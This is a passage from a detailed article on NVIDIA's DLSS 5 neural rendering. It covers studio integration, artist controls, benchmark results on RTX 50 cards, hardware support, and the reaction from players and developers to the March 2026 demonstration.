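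Gaijin Entertainment had to change how its engine handles colour before it could add DLSS 5 to *War Thunder*. NVIDIA's *What's New for Game Developers* (2026) reports that Gaijin runs DLSS 5 on a frame in sRGB, the standard colour format for ordinary screens, and then converts the result back to linear HDR. Linear HDR values are proportional to the amount of light, so the sun can be thousands of times brighter than a wall, while sRGB values can't go above the screen's white. A mistake in either conversion would shift the colours before artists made any adjustments. Gaijin also runs the network before adding post-processing effects and the interface, so that it doesn't alter the text and gauges on the screen.

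Players can turn the effect on or off. In *NBA 2K27* the switch is in the video settings under "DLSS Neural Rendering", and the F9 key also turns the effect on and off during games and replays, according to 2K's support page. The studio Everstone may also let players choose the model, a plan reported in Nvidia's AI-generated summary of the interview. The artists would then have to approve every model on offer.

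### How far the controls reach

An artist can choose where the network acts, how strongly, and which model to use. The artist can also refuse any change by setting its strength to zero, but cannot describe a different change and have the network make it. This control is narrower than the promise in Nvidia's launch article that "the artist directs what may change".

The network might give an old sailor smooth, slightly oily skin when the art director wants it dry and cracked. Turning down Structure Intensity makes the skin less oily, but only by bringing back the flat skin of the original frame. Another model might happen to make it drier. If none does, developers have no other slider to try. PC Gamer had expected them to have some kind of text prompt for such requests and was disappointed in March to find none. A likely reason, given by HotHardware, is that Nvidia made the model fast by specialising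 it, so it can no longer produce images from text.

Artists have long used tools that produce results they don't draw by hand, such as cloth simulation. If a simulated cloak hangs wrongly, the studio can change the fabric's weight or stiffness, but DLSS 5 has no equivalent setting for skin. Jon Peddie Research similarly distinguishes a renderer, which follows rules set by artists and engineers, from a generative model, which adds an interpretation.

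The artist can still change the network's input, for example by painting cracks into the sailor's skin texture or moving a lamp to alter the shadows. But players with DLSS 5 switched off would see the new texture too, unless the studio kept two versions. The artist would also have to run the network to find out whether the change had worked.

These controls help least in games that do not aim for realism. After the criticism in March, Jensen Huang promised cartoon and glass styles, and after SIGGRAPH, Club386 asked where they were. With the models Nvidia has shown, the developer of a cartoon-like game can reduce the realism but cannot improve the cartoon style. Nvidia says it is working on more controls with its partners.

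### What a studio has to test

Jon Peddie Research expects studios to test the network's output as carefully as they test shaders and textures. Everstone's artists and engineers already ask whether characters are still recognisable, whether fabric, leather and metal still look distinct, and whether the new lighting spoils the mood of a scene. They found that a setting could make the surroundings more striking while faces or the colour palette drifted from the intended look, so they had to find another balance. Gaijin compared *War Thunder* with a reference look to make sure vehicles kept their markings and worn surfaces, and tested air, ground and naval combat separately.

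A game with 30 important characters, four kinds of lighting and three candidate models has 360 combinations to check, even before developers adjust any settings. The player's graphics settings add more, because a face that the art director approved with ray tracing on may look different with it off. If players can design their own characters, the studio can check only a sample of the faces.

Developers should check the results in motion, because screenshots cannot show flicker. A studio that uses different models indoors and outdoors should also test a character walking through a doorway, because the face could change when the model switches.

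Some of this work has to be done again after release. According to NVIDIA's *DLSS 5 Comes To Hogwarts Legacy & RTX Spark* (2026), *NBA 2K27* was due to move to a new model, twice as fast, on 16 October. The first version had come out only six weeks earlier. The headline of TechRadar's *'Half the GPU overhead' with 'comparable visual fidelity'* suggests that the new pictures are about as good as the old ones, but they may still differ. Because the output is repeatable, a studio can run the same recorded frames through both models and have a program pick out the faces that changed most. An artist then has to decide whether those changes are acceptable.

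## What DLSS 5 costs in speed and memory

In its launch article, Nvidia says an RTX 5090 can run *NBA 2K27* with DLSS 5 at up to 370 frames per second in 4K. TechSpot found in the footnotes to Nvidia's charts that the test used 6X Multi Frame Generation, which inserts five of every six displayed frames, so the game itself was rendering about 62 frames per second. The RTX 5080 displayed 233 frames per second, of which the game rendered about 39. Both cards also used Super Resolution in Performance mode, so the game rendered at 1080p.

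Nvidia's charts for lower resolutions used 6X as well, with Super Resolution in Quality mode. Dividing by six gives these render rates:

| Card | 4K | 1440p | 1080p |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 62 | 99 | 133 |
| RTX 5080 | 39 | 69 | 100 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | – | 59 | 88 |
| RTX 5070 | – | 44 | 64 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | – | – | 54 |
| RTX 5060 | – | – | 43 |

With Frame Generation off, the render rates would be somewhat higher, because making the inserted frames also takes time.

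Another Nvidia slide compared 370 frames per second "with DLSS on" with a DLSS-off figure that TechSpot read as 227 and Tom's Hardware's *DLSS 5 officially launches inside NBA 2K27* gave as 240. Turning DLSS on raised the displayed frame rate by more than half, but the number of frames the game rendered each second fell from 227, all at full 4K, to 62. Nvidia changed three settings at once, so the slide doesn't show how much of that fall came from DLSS 5. Nvidia published no test in which DLSS 5 was the only difference.

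### Tests with DLSS 5 on and off

TechSpot ran that test on release day, with seven RTX 50 cards and no inserted frames. At 4K and maximum settings, turning DLSS 5 on cut the RTX 5090's frame rate by 60 per cent, from 192 frames per second to 76. The RTX 5080 dropped from 185 to 53 and the RTX 5070 from 124 to 33. At 1440p, the RTX 5080 dropped from 221 to 102 and the 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti from 165 to 50.

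TechSpot also estimated how long the neural pass takes, by converting both frame rates to frame times and subtracting:

pass time = 1,000/(frame rate with DLSS 5 on) − 1,000/(frame rate with it off)

On the RTX 5090 at 4K, DLSS 5 raises the frame time from 5.2 milliseconds to 13.2. TechSpot puts the network's pass at 7.9 milliseconds, which is about one and a half times as long as the rest of the frame takes.

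| Card | Frames per second with DLSS 5: 4K | 1440p | 1080p | Pass time in ms: 4K | 1440p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 76 | 134 | 182 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| RTX 5080 | 53 | 102 | 142 | 13.7 | 6.1 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 44 | 86 | 126 | 17.0 | 7.8 |
| RTX 5070 | 33 | 67 | just over 100 | 22.1 | 10.2 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16 GB | – | 50 | 78 | 31.1 | 14.1 |
| RTX 5060 | 21 | 46 | 73 | 37.8 | 16.9 |
| RTX 5050 | – | 33 | under 60 | 53.1 | 24.0 |

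The frame rates reflect differences in settings as well as in the cards. The RTX 5090 rendered at full 4K, while cards further down the table used Quality upscaling, and TechSpot lowered the game's graphics settings to Low for the last two. The pass times are easier to compare because they exclude the time spent on the rest of the frame.

Other testers got similar results. Notebookcheck's *First DLSS 5 game tested* reports that Digital Foundry, an outlet that analyses game graphics, measured a drop from 128.4 to 62.7 frames per second on an RTX 5090 at 4K, with a pass time of 8.3 milliseconds. DSOGaming got 63 frames per second at 4K with DLSS 5 on. PC Gamer's *I've found DLSS 5 can slash frame rates by up to 73%* reports that the 73 per cent loss was on a machine with an RTX 5080. TechSpot had found a 71 per cent loss with that card at 4K.

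Engadget's *NVIDIA's DLSS 5 adds subtle details to NBA 2K27* reports a drop from 240 to 150 frames per second on an RTX 5090 at 4K. If the DLSS 5 pass takes 7.9 milliseconds, 150 is too high, because the pass alone would limit the card to 127 rendered frames per second. Engadget probably had Frame Generation on, in which case the card could have rendered only 75 of the 150 frames displayed each second.

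### Why the percentages differ

Digital Foundry's RTX 5090 lost 51 per cent of its frame rate and TechSpot's lost 60 per cent, though the DLSS 5 pass took nearly the same time in both tests. The percentages differ because TechSpot's game was running faster to begin with. Adding 8 milliseconds to a 5-millisecond frame lowers the frame rate by a larger percentage than adding 8 milliseconds to an 8-millisecond frame.

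The same thing probably explains why the RTX 5060 lost only 41 per cent in Digital Foundry's test, less than any of the faster cards, but 70 per cent in TechSpot's test at 1080p. TechSpot had turned the settings down to Low, and without DLSS 5 the game was running at its limit of 240 frames per second.

*NBA 2K27* is a fairly light game to run, as HotHardware pointed out, so percentages from it will overstate the loss in a heavier one. A path-traced game that runs at 40 frames per second on an RTX 5090 takes 25 milliseconds per frame. With the September model at 4K, each frame would take 32.9 milliseconds and the game would run at 30 frames per second, a loss of 24 per cent. That is a smaller percentage loss than the 60 per cent in *NBA 2K27*, but the resulting frame rate is also well below the 76 frames per second in that game.

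### Why lower settings barely help

Lowering the graphics settings, the usual fix for a slow game, raised the frame rate only slightly with DLSS 5 on when TechSpot tested it on the RTX 5090 at 4K. The game ran at 76 frames per second on maximum settings, 78 on High and 85 on Low, or 11.8 milliseconds per frame on Low. With DLSS 5 off, the game on Low hit what seems to be a built-in cap of 240 frames per second, or 4.2 milliseconds per frame.

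These figures give a second estimate of the pass time. If the card finishes rendering a frame before it starts the pass, everything else takes at most 4.2 of the 11.8 milliseconds on Low, so the pass takes at least 7.6. It could take a little longer, because the game may have been able to run faster without the cap. This estimate agrees well with the 7.9 milliseconds from the test at maximum settings.

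At a given resolution, the pass takes the same time at every graphics setting because the network's work depends on how many pixels it processes, and hardly at all on what they show. A renderer does less work when a scene has fewer lights or the player turns off ray tracing, but the network does about the same number of multiplications for an empty court as for a full arena. TechSpot found that the pass took 2.2 times as long at 4K as at 1440p on average, which is close to the 2.25-fold difference in pixel count. On an RTX 5090, the pass takes just under a billionth of a second per pixel. At 4K, that adds up to nearly half the time available for each frame at 60 frames per second.

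The speed of the Tensor Cores accounts for most of the difference between cards. According to Nvidia, the RTX 5080's Tensor Cores can do 2.4 times as many AI operations per second as the RTX 5060 Ti's. TechSpot found that the RTX 5080 ran the pass about 2.3 times as fast.

Upscaling, the usual remedy for a slow game, doesn't help much either. In *NBA 2K27* the pass comes after Super Resolution, so the network has to process all 8.3 million pixels of a 4K picture even if the game rendered only a quarter of them. TechSpot's test of the RTX 5060 Ti at 1440p shows the effect:

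| RTX 5060 Ti at 1440p | DLSS 5 off | DLSS 5 on | Difference in frame time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 129 | 46 | 14.0 ms |
| Quality upscaling | 165 | 50 | 13.9 ms |

Upscaling saved about 1.7 milliseconds per frame whether DLSS 5 was on or off. This raised the frame rate by 28 per cent with DLSS 5 off, but by only 9 per cent with it on. With DLSS 5 on, stronger upscaling gave no further gain.

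TechSpot contrasts this with path tracing, which is also very demanding. Upscaling lets the card trace paths for fewer pixels, which can often raise a path-traced game from 40 frames per second to more than 60. A player who gets 40 with DLSS 5 on can make the same gain only by lowering the output resolution, which makes the picture blurry on a monitor built for a higher one.

Some modders have moved the pass ahead of upscaling. At 4K in Performance mode, the network would then process a quarter of the pixels, and the pass should take about 2 milliseconds on an RTX 5090. But Super Resolution would have to enlarge the generated detail. If a generated pore moved slightly between frames, Super Resolution might blur it away when it combined the frames.

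### Which cards can reach 60 frames per second

Since the pass time hardly changes, it sets a limit on the frame rate that no setting can raise. At 60 frames per second, the game and the pass have to share 16.7 milliseconds. With the September model at 4K, the pass alone took longer than that on every card below the RTX 5080. On the RTX 5080, it left 3 milliseconds for the game, so a game would have to run at 332 frames per second without DLSS 5 to reach 60 with it. On the RTX 5090, the game would have to run at 114 frames per second without DLSS 5.

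At 1440p, the required starting frame rates were more realistic: 77 frames per second on the RTX 5090, 95 on the RTX 5080, 113 on the RTX 5070 Ti and 156 on the RTX 5070. The RTX 5060 Ti needed 387, which is possible only in theory.

In this game, DLSS 5 is playable at 1440p, where an RTX 5070 Ti renders 86 frames per second, and at 1080p, where an RTX 5060 Ti renders 78, though both cards would run far faster without it. At 4K, only a card selling for about $5,000 gave an acceptable frame rate. TechSpot concluded that the launch version was "pretty much in tech demo territory", which is fair for 4K but too harsh for the lower resolutions.

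### What inserted frames hide

Nvidia's answer to the low render rates is Multi Frame Generation. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia DLSS 5 on an RTX 5090 laptop* tested each level of it, on a Lenovo gaming laptop at 1440p with Quality upscaling. The render rates in this table are the displayed rates divided by the number of displayed frames per rendered frame:

| Setting | Displayed frame rate | Render rate | Measured delay |
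|---|---|---|---|
| DLSS 5 off, no inserted frames | 149.6 | 149.6 | – |
| DLSS 5 on, no inserted frames | 56.8 | 56.8 | – |
| DLSS 5 on, 2X | 96.7 | 48.4 | 60.8 ms |
| DLSS 5 on, 4X | 164.3 | 41.1 | 70.0 ms |
| DLSS 5 on, 6X | 217.4 | 36.2 | 74.7 ms |

From the first row to the last, the DLSS features together raised the displayed frame rate by 45 per cent, while the number of frames the game rendered each second fell to a quarter. Movement on the screen would look smoother than with everything off, but the game would respond to the controller only 36 times a second. Inserting the frames also slows rendering. At 6X, the game rendered about a third fewer frames than with DLSS 5 alone.

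When connected to a 4K monitor, the same laptop dropped from 104.8 to 28.0 frames per second. With 6X, it displayed 130.9 frames per second and rendered about 22, and the delay reached 126.6 milliseconds. Changing from Quality to Performance upscaling barely changed the render rate.

Notebookcheck didn't measure the delay with Frame Generation off, so its results don't show how much of the delay came from DLSS 5. DLSS 5 must add at least the time its pass takes, because the card can't display the frame until the pass finishes. On this laptop, the pass took about 11 milliseconds at 1440p and 26 at 4K. The wait that interpolation adds also grows as the render rate falls. At 6X, it is about 13 milliseconds at 62 rendered frames per second and about 21 at 39. Notebookcheck's reviewer still described the input lag as minimal, even at 6X, so some players may not mind.

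Desktop results are not a reliable guide to laptop cards with the same name. The laptop RTX 5090 took more than three times as long as the desktop RTX 5090 on the 4K pass, which puts it between a desktop RTX 5070 and an RTX 5060 Ti.

Average frame rates also leave out brief stutters. At 1440p with no inserted frames, Notebookcheck reported 26.4 frames per second for the slowest 0.1 per cent of frames with DLSS 5 on, compared with 75.9 with it off. A basketball shot depends on when the player releases the ball, so one late frame can matter more to the player than the average frame rate.

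Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked the real DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27* also reports that the game needed Frame Generation to be playable on a laptop with an RTX 5070 Ti, and that menus and replays felt as if they were "trudging through molasses". They would feel this slow if the game stopped inserting generated frames there and showed only the rendered ones.

### Memory and power

A graphics card has its own memory, called VRAM, which holds the game's textures and shapes and the frame in progress. With DLSS 5 on, it must also hold the neural network's weights and the intermediate results of the network's calculations. TechSpot got a VRAM warning on the RTX 5060, which has 8 gigabytes, and had to lower the game's settings to Low to clear it. On such a card, the player may have to give up texture quality or other detail to make room for DLSS 5.

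*Nvidia DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27 analyisert*, Andermahr's test for the German site ComputerBase, found that DLSS 5 clearly raises the card's power draw, as well as slowing the game a lot. One likely reason is that a card running a light game spends part of its time waiting for the processor or for a frame-rate cap, and the DLSS 5 pass keeps it busy during that time.

The energy used per rendered frame rises even more than the power draw. With DLSS 5 on, TechSpot's RTX 5090 took 2.5 times as long to render each frame, so each frame would use 2.5 times as much energy at constant power, and more if the power draw also rises.

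### From March to October

Nvidia says it made DLSS 5 five times faster between the March demonstration, which used two RTX 5090s, and the September release. Edward Liu of Nvidia told reporters that it ran on one card after two months. He attributed the gain to a smaller model, better training, more efficient low-level code and tuning for the RTX 50 cards, according to TweakTown. GamesBeat's *Nvidia’s DLSS 5 looks compelling in NBA 2K* quotes Liu's figure as seven times, but the figure in Nvidia's own article is five.

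Nobody outside Nvidia can check either number, because the company has published no pass times for the March demonstration. If the factor of five is exact, a 4K frame would have taken about 40 milliseconds (5 × 7.9). That would have limited the demonstration to 25 frames per second, even with a whole card dedicated to the network, unless it ran at a lower resolution.

On 16 October 2026, *NBA 2K27* received a new DLSS 5 model. According to TechSpot's *DLSS 5 Just Got a Lot Faster, but Is It Worth Using?*, it has 24 per cent fewer parameters than the previous model, takes half as long to run and uses 20 per cent less VRAM. If computation had fallen only in proportion to the parameters, the model would still take 76 per cent as long to run, so Nvidia probably also changed how the network uses its parameters or how efficiently the card runs it.

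Halving the pass time doesn't double the frame rate, because the rest of the frame takes as long as before. On TechSpot's RTX 5090, halving a 7.9-millisecond pass would cut the frame time from 13.2 to about 9.2 milliseconds. The frame rate would rise from 76 to about 109 frames per second, or 1.4 times. These results are calculated from the September tests, not measured, but they match Nvidia's claim of a 1.4-fold gain in *NBA 2K27*.

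The gain should be larger on slower cards, where the pass takes up more of the frame. With TechSpot's pass times, the same calculation gives about 83 frames per second on the RTX 5080 at 4K, up from 53, and about 102 on the RTX 5070 at 1440p, up from 67. The RTX 5070 Ti could also reach 60 frames per second at 4K in a game that runs at about 120 without DLSS 5. On the RTX 5060, the 4K pass would still take nearly 19 milliseconds, which is too long for 60 frames per second.

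TechSpot retested the RTX 50 cards with the new model and found that the pass ran nearly twice as fast as before. It reported big gains at 1440p on the RTX 5070 and 5070 Ti. It judged DLSS 5 playable at 1080p, with reservations, even on the RTX 5050, which it had called "completely useless for DLSS 5" in September. TechSpot still described the overall loss of speed as heavy. This is consistent with the calculation, in which the RTX 5090, at 109 frames per second, would still be 43 per cent slower than with DLSS 5 off.

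Nvidia said in September that its "optimization curve isn't flattening out". The October model supports this, since it brought a twofold gain within six weeks. Outsiders can't easily judge how much further the optimization can go, because Nvidia hasn't published the size of the network or how much of the Tensor Cores' capacity it uses.

### Which hardware can run it

DLSS 5 officially needs a GeForce RTX 50 card or laptop. It is also available on the Ultimate tier of GeForce NOW, Nvidia's streaming service, which runs the game on an RTX 5080-class machine in a data centre. In October, Nvidia also announced DLSS 5 for laptops with its RTX Spark hardware.

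RTX 40 cards still lack official support for DLSS 5, which Nvidia announced for the RTX 50 series only. Within days of the leak in late August, modders had it running on RTX 40 cards, and later on every generation back to the RTX 20. Around the time of the release, Nvidia told reporters that it planned "to work on expanding official support" to the RTX 40 series after further tuning performance on the RTX 50 cards. Andermahr thought that criticism had made the company reconsider. Nvidia gave no date, and in mid-October TechRadar still wrote in the headline of its article on the faster model that gamers wanted it on more GPUs.

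Nvidia has no obvious technical reason to leave out the RTX 40 cards. The network uses 8-bit numbers, which both the RTX 40 and RTX 50 Tensor Cores can multiply directly, and TechSpot notes that the RTX 4090 is faster than the RTX 5080 in many games. TechSpot suspected that Nvidia wanted to keep DLSS 5 exclusive to help sell new cards, but called this pure speculation.

The case for the RTX 20 and 30 cards is weaker, and Nvidia has not promised to support DLSS 5 on them. They lack hardware for this kind of 8-bit number, so modders had to convert the network to 16-bit numbers to get more than a few frames per second. The RTX 3090, the fastest of these cards that TechSpot discusses, is roughly as fast as an RTX 5070 in many current games, but the RTX 5070 could barely run the September model at 1440p even with the 8-bit hardware.

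### Does it need less computation?

In every test, a game needed more computation with DLSS 5 on than with it off, because DLSS 5 adds a step without replacing any of the game's rendering. This contradicts the claim of "less computation" if the claim is comparing the game with DLSS 5 on and off. Nvidia can say that DLSS 5, Super Resolution and Multi Frame Generation together "deliver higher frame rates", but the increase comes from the two older features. A player could use both without DLSS 5 and get a much higher render rate.

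DLSS 5 does more computation, but on every pixel of the finished picture, so Huang's remark in January about doing "more and more computation on fewer and fewer pixels" is half right for it.

The claim is stronger if it means that DLSS 5 needs less computation than conventional rendering would for the same realism. TechSpot's RTX 5090 took 5.2 milliseconds to render a 4K frame without DLSS 5 and 13.2 with it. If a developer used the extra time for conventional rendering in a path-traced game, the card could trace at most two and a half times as many paths per pixel. Grain shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so this would reduce it by at most about 37 per cent. The extra paths also couldn't add the hair strands and skin layers that the scene lacks.

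Nvidia's argument may be strongest on memory. According to the launch article, DLSS 5 lets studios add detail that they lack the computing time and VRAM to build and render themselves. The network needs the same amount of memory whether an arena holds ten people or ten thousand, while rendering realistic hair and skin conventionally would need more with every new character. This doesn't help someone whose 8-gigabyte card is already full, but in a crowded scene DLSS 5 could need less memory than rendering the same detail conventionally.

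Film rendering, Nvidia's favourite comparison, supports the claim less than it seems to. A film frame that takes an hour to render takes about 450,000 times as long as the September pass on an RTX 5090. But the film renderer calculates where the light goes, while DLSS 5 estimates how the result would probably look, and nobody has shown that viewers find the two equally realistic. The comparison also leaves out the computing Nvidia used to train the network, though Nvidia does this once for all players, so it matters less with each game that uses DLSS 5.

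The answer probably also depends on the effect. Light scattering through skin and hair takes a lot of computation to simulate, so estimating it in 8 milliseconds is likely to be much faster. But a ray tracer can calculate many contact shadows correctly from the scene as it is, with a few short rays per pixel. For a game that mainly lacks good shadows, ray tracing may be the faster way to improve the picture.

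A proper test would rebuild one character from *NBA 2K27* with individual hairs and layered skin, render it conventionally until viewers judged it as realistic as the DLSS 5 version, and compare the computing time for the two. Neither Nvidia nor any of the September testers has published such a comparison, so the second claim is plausible but untested.

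## How players and developers reacted to the March demonstration

Within minutes of the announcement, people on social media were calling DLSS 5 an "AI slop filter", according to PC Gamer's *DLSS 5 clearly overwrites game characters with AI beauty standards*. "Slop" is the usual insult for AI content that looks cheap and mass-produced. Most complaints were about faces, especially that of Grace Ashcroft, the heroine of *Resident Evil Requiem*.

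### What people said had changed

Tyler Wilde, writing in PC Gamer, saw fuller lips and sharper cheekbones on Grace with DLSS 5 on. Wilde replayed the video several times to check whether new lighting could explain this, and saw "a substantially altered face" every time. ScreenHub's *Nvidia's new AI-powered DLSS 5 rendering system for video games* also listed eye shadow, lip liner, eyebrow pencil and contouring among the changes, and said DLSS 5 had turned a pale, sunken-eyed FBI analyst into a supermodel. Critics called this "yassifying", slang for putting a photo through beauty filters until the person looks glamorous and rather generic.

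Lighting may explain more of the change than Wilde thought. DLSS 5 is designed to darken the small shadows on a face. Like contouring makeup, a darker hollow under a cheekbone makes the bone look sharper, and a darker shadow under the lower lip makes the lip look fuller. But players who dislike the new face have little reason to care whether shape or shadow caused the change.

The network may also have treated light as hair colour. OpenCritic's *Capcom And Ubisoft Developers Were Reportedly Unaware Of Nvidia's Controversial DLSS 5* criticised it for turning the light filtering through Grace's hair into blonde highlights. A network that has only the finished frame could easily produce that error.

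Other complaints were about mood. ScreenHub wrote that DLSS 5 had weakened the shadows around Grace and in the rooms behind her, making a deliberately gloomy horror game look less gloomy. FRVR's *DLSS 5 should make you realise that games should look like games* compared the new lighting to beauty adverts and said *Starfield*'s characters looked uncanny because their makers had not designed them for such light. But Jeff Kampman of Tom's Hardware, who saw *Starfield* live, wrote that its "dead-eyed" characters "practically come alive".

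Some critics also saw racial bias. A developer known as SolidPlasma told Kotaku that DLSS 5 usually "whitewashes" characters, and TweakTown wrote that it had altered some faces to fit a Western standard of beauty. The demonstrations contained too few faces to test this properly.

Nvidia's choice of pictures made the reaction worse. In *What NVIDIA Actually Got Wrong with the DLSS 5 Reveal*, Palumbo (2026) defended neural rendering but blamed the company for promoting the most dramatic picture of Grace. Far fewer people discussed another Nvidia comparison that improved the lighting while keeping her facial structure largely intact.

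### Votes and polls

VGC's *Nvidia's DLSS 5 reveal trailer only has 16% likes on YouTube* counted the votes on Nvidia's videos in the first days:

| Video | Likes | Dislikes | Share of likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal trailer | 16,107 | 82,515 | 16.3% |
| *Resident Evil Requiem* | 2,675 | 15,300 | 14.9% |
| *Starfield* | 1,510 | 6,751 | 18.2% |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 3,924 | 17,016 | 18.7% |
| *EA Sports FC* | 717 | 4,232 | 14.5% |
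| Zorah | 12,290 | 20,863 | 37.0% |

The dislike count is less certain than the like count because YouTube has hidden dislikes since 2021. Kotaku's *Nvidia's Loathed DLSS 5 AI Sloppifier Is Getting Slaughtered On YouTube* explains that people now see them through a browser extension. Such extensions generally have to estimate the total from their own users' votes. People who don't play games on a PC could also have voted after hearing about the row.

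The votes probably reflect reactions to the announcement more than to the individual pictures. The football game did slightly worse than *Requiem*, though few of the published complaints were about footballers. Zorah, Nvidia's own demonstration scene, did much better than any commercial game, perhaps because it had no original characters that players wanted to keep unchanged.

PC Gamer was one of two websites that polled their readers in the spring. *71% of you say you could never be convinced to turn on DLSS 5* reports that 37 per cent objected on ethical grounds and would never use it, however good it looked. Another 34 per cent ruled it out. Of the rest, 10 per cent were already convinced, 9 per cent would use it in certain games, and 10 per cent would use it if the results looked less like AI images. PC Gamer did not say how many people voted. Its writer suspected that some of those who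 refused would waver if a beautiful game came out that ran DLSS 5 on a single graphics card.

A poll by the hardware site TechPowerUp got about 20,000 votes, according to TweakTown's *58% of gamers don't want DLSS 5 altering their games*. In the poll, 58 per cent chose "AI shouldn't be altering games", and 28 per cent wanted to see results in real games first. The other 14 per cent said either that DLSS 5 was better than native rendering or that it was welcome only if it raised the frame rate.

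Readers of these sites follow graphics hardware closely and chose whether to vote, so neither poll measures the opinion of players in general. The polls are still good evidence that many people most likely to buy an expensive graphics card disliked the idea, a large share of them on principle.

### The artist's intent

Karla Ortiz, a concept artist, called DLSS 5 disrespectful to game artists and wrote, "If devs wanted to lean in to hyper realism, they would." Kotaku's *We Spoke To Game Devs And All Of Them Hate DLSS 5* collected this and many similar comments. Andi Santagata, who has worked on big-budget and independent games, said the model makes averaged guesses about how things should look, so players who turn it on never see what the developers intended. Mike York, who worked on *Red Dead Redemption 2*, called the result "a complete AI re-render".

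Alexander Battaglia of Digital Foundry said the actress whose likeness Capcom used for Grace had probably approved the character's appearance to some degree, according to Kotaku's *Digital Foundry Addresses DLSS 5 Blowback*. He said DLSS 5 had then removed what was unique about that appearance. Battaglia also compared the change to George Lucas altering the original *Star Wars* films. Lucas was altering his own work, so for Battaglia even the creator's approval would not necessarily make a change welcome.

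The day after the keynote, Paul Alcorn of Tom's Hardware asked Huang about the complaint that DLSS 5 made games look worse, more alike, or like Nvidia's idea of a game. "Well, first of all, they're completely wrong," Huang said (*Jensen Huang says gamers are 'completely wrong' about DLSS 5*, Tom's Hardware, 2026). He argued that developers keep direct control of everything in the game and can fine-tune the AI to match their style. Nvidia likewise said in a comment pinned under the trailer that DLSS 5 was "not a filter" and left studios in full artistic control.

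This only partly answers the objection. The controls were real, and Nvidia had listed them in its announcement on the first day. A studio that dislikes Grace's new lips can weaken the effect there or ship the game without DLSS 5. But people were judging the pictures Nvidia had chosen to advertise the technology, and any changes a studio might make by the autumn would not make those pictures faithful.

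Some of Huang's explanation was also misleading. He said DLSS 5 was not post-processing but "generative control at the geometry level", although Nvidia had written a day earlier that the model works from each frame's colours and motion vectors. The game's geometry determines the frame the network starts from, which may be what he meant. The term "fine-tune" was also misleading, because developers could not train the model further.

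### Will games come to look alike?

Battaglia thought the model was "over-averaging and over-perfecting" people, as AI does in other media, presumably because it had learned from stock images of certain types of people. A developer quoted in Push Square's *PS5 game devs collectively clown on Nvidia's controversial DLSS 5 tech* (2026) feared that games would all turn "hyper realistic" and that artists might become lazy if they expected DLSS 5 to fix their work. The worry about games looking alike is reasonable, because if many studios use one model that has learned to render skin one way, their characters will probably have similar skin.

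Huang was more sympathetic on Lex Fridman's podcast soon afterwards. PC Gamer's *'I don't love AI slop myself' says Nvidia chief Jensen Huang* reports that he also agreed that AI-generated content increasingly looks similar, though he called it beautiful. He said players had mistaken DLSS 5 for something applied to games after the artists finished. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says he's 'empathetic' to DLSS 5 concerns*, the rest of his argument had barely changed: the artist determines the geometry, and DLSS 5 "enhances, but it doesn't change anything".

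Keeping the geometry doesn't solve this problem, because the sameness would come from the light and skin, which DLSS 5 does change. Huang's better answer was that artists might one day describe a style in words or supply an example for the model to imitate, which would let two studios get very different results from the same frame. But this was a prediction, and the controls in the September release don't accept prompts or examples.

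Nvidia also said it was targeting only photorealistic games, according to the headline of GamesRadar+'s *Nvidia says it's only targeting "photorealistic" games with DLSS 5*. This should reassure developers of cartoon-like games, but it doesn't address concerns about *Requiem* or *Starfield*, which have their own look even though they aim for realism.

### Generative AI in art

Many critics would have objected to DLSS 5 even if its images had looked good. Dave Oshry, co-founder of the independent publisher New Blood Interactive, urged players and developers to resist it as they had resisted NFTs, the digital collectibles that some publishers tried to add to games. "At this rate, why make game art at all?" he asked in an interview quoted by TechSpot. He also said that Nvidia had trained the model on pictures of Instagram models, but this was a jibe about how the faces looked, since Nvidia has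 not published its training images.

Rami Ismail, co-creator of *Nuclear Throne*, sarcastically told Kotaku that it was a lifelong dream to have a huge company smear slop over years of work while "shushing into my ear that I'm in full artistic control". Ismail suspected that Nvidia's real audience was investors, who need to believe that demand for AI chips will last. A game development student told Kotaku that the news felt like another punch in a long beating, and that there seemed to be "no future for me or my craft".

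Huang replied that DLSS 5 is "very different than generative AI; it's content-control generative AI". On the podcast he called it "just one more tool", like the skin shaders Nvidia had given developers in recent years.

Saying that the game controls the output does not answer people who worry about where the training images came from or about artists losing their jobs. Huang's own announcement had also said that DLSS 5 used generative AI. The comparison with skin shaders is weak too, because programmers write a skin shader and artists choose its settings, whereas DLSS 5 learned to render skin from images. Players who object on principle can at least leave DLSS 5 off.

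Oshry's question applies better to other systems than to DLSS 5, which needs a finished frame, so someone still has to make the art. Oshry went on to ask why developers shouldn't just draw some shapes and let AI generate the rest. Seven months later, Matrix-Game 4.0 did something similar with plain blocks.

### The price of the hardware

The two expensive graphics cards in each March demonstration machine also drew complaints. "The average gamer is unable to afford the hardware," Cullen Dwyer, a designer at the studio Doinksoft, told Kotaku. Other developers pointed out that AI data centres, which Nvidia supplies, were making PC parts scarcer and more expensive. Dwyer concluded that the safest commercial choice was now to make a game that ran on cheap hardware, such as a horror game in the blocky style of the first PlayStation.

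Nvidia kept its promise that the released version would need only one card, so this reply proved more reliable than the others. But making the model faster could not resolve the complaint that Nvidia's main business was pushing up the price of PC parts.

### What the partner studios said

Nvidia's announcement included endorsements from three executives. Todd Howard, the head of Bethesda Game Studios, said DLSS 5 let a game's artistic style "shine through" the usual limits of real-time rendering. Jun Takeuchi of Capcom called it an important step for visual fidelity and said it would immerse players further in *Resident Evil*. Charlie Guillemot, co-chief executive of Ubisoft's subsidiary Vantage Studios, said it "changes what we can promise to players".

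Howard gave the strongest support. In Pure Xbox's *Bethesda says Starfield looks amazing with Nvidia's DLSS 5* (2026), he says that Bethesda had run DLSS 5 in *Starfield* and played it, and that "it was amazing how it brought it to life". Wccftech's *Bethesda Says DLSS 5 Demo Is a "Very Early Look"* adds that, according to Digital Foundry, Howard had always wanted his games to look like this, but the available technology had not allowed it.

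This contradicts Ortiz, at least for *Starfield*. Ortiz assumed that developers had chosen how their games look, while Howard said that technical limits had forced *Starfield*'s look on its developers. Both can be right about different parts of the same frame. Bethesda presumably didn't want shadows to be missing under a coffee maker, but the shape and expression of a face are more likely to be deliberate. Howard is also a business partner of Nvidia and only one of the many people who made *Starfield*.

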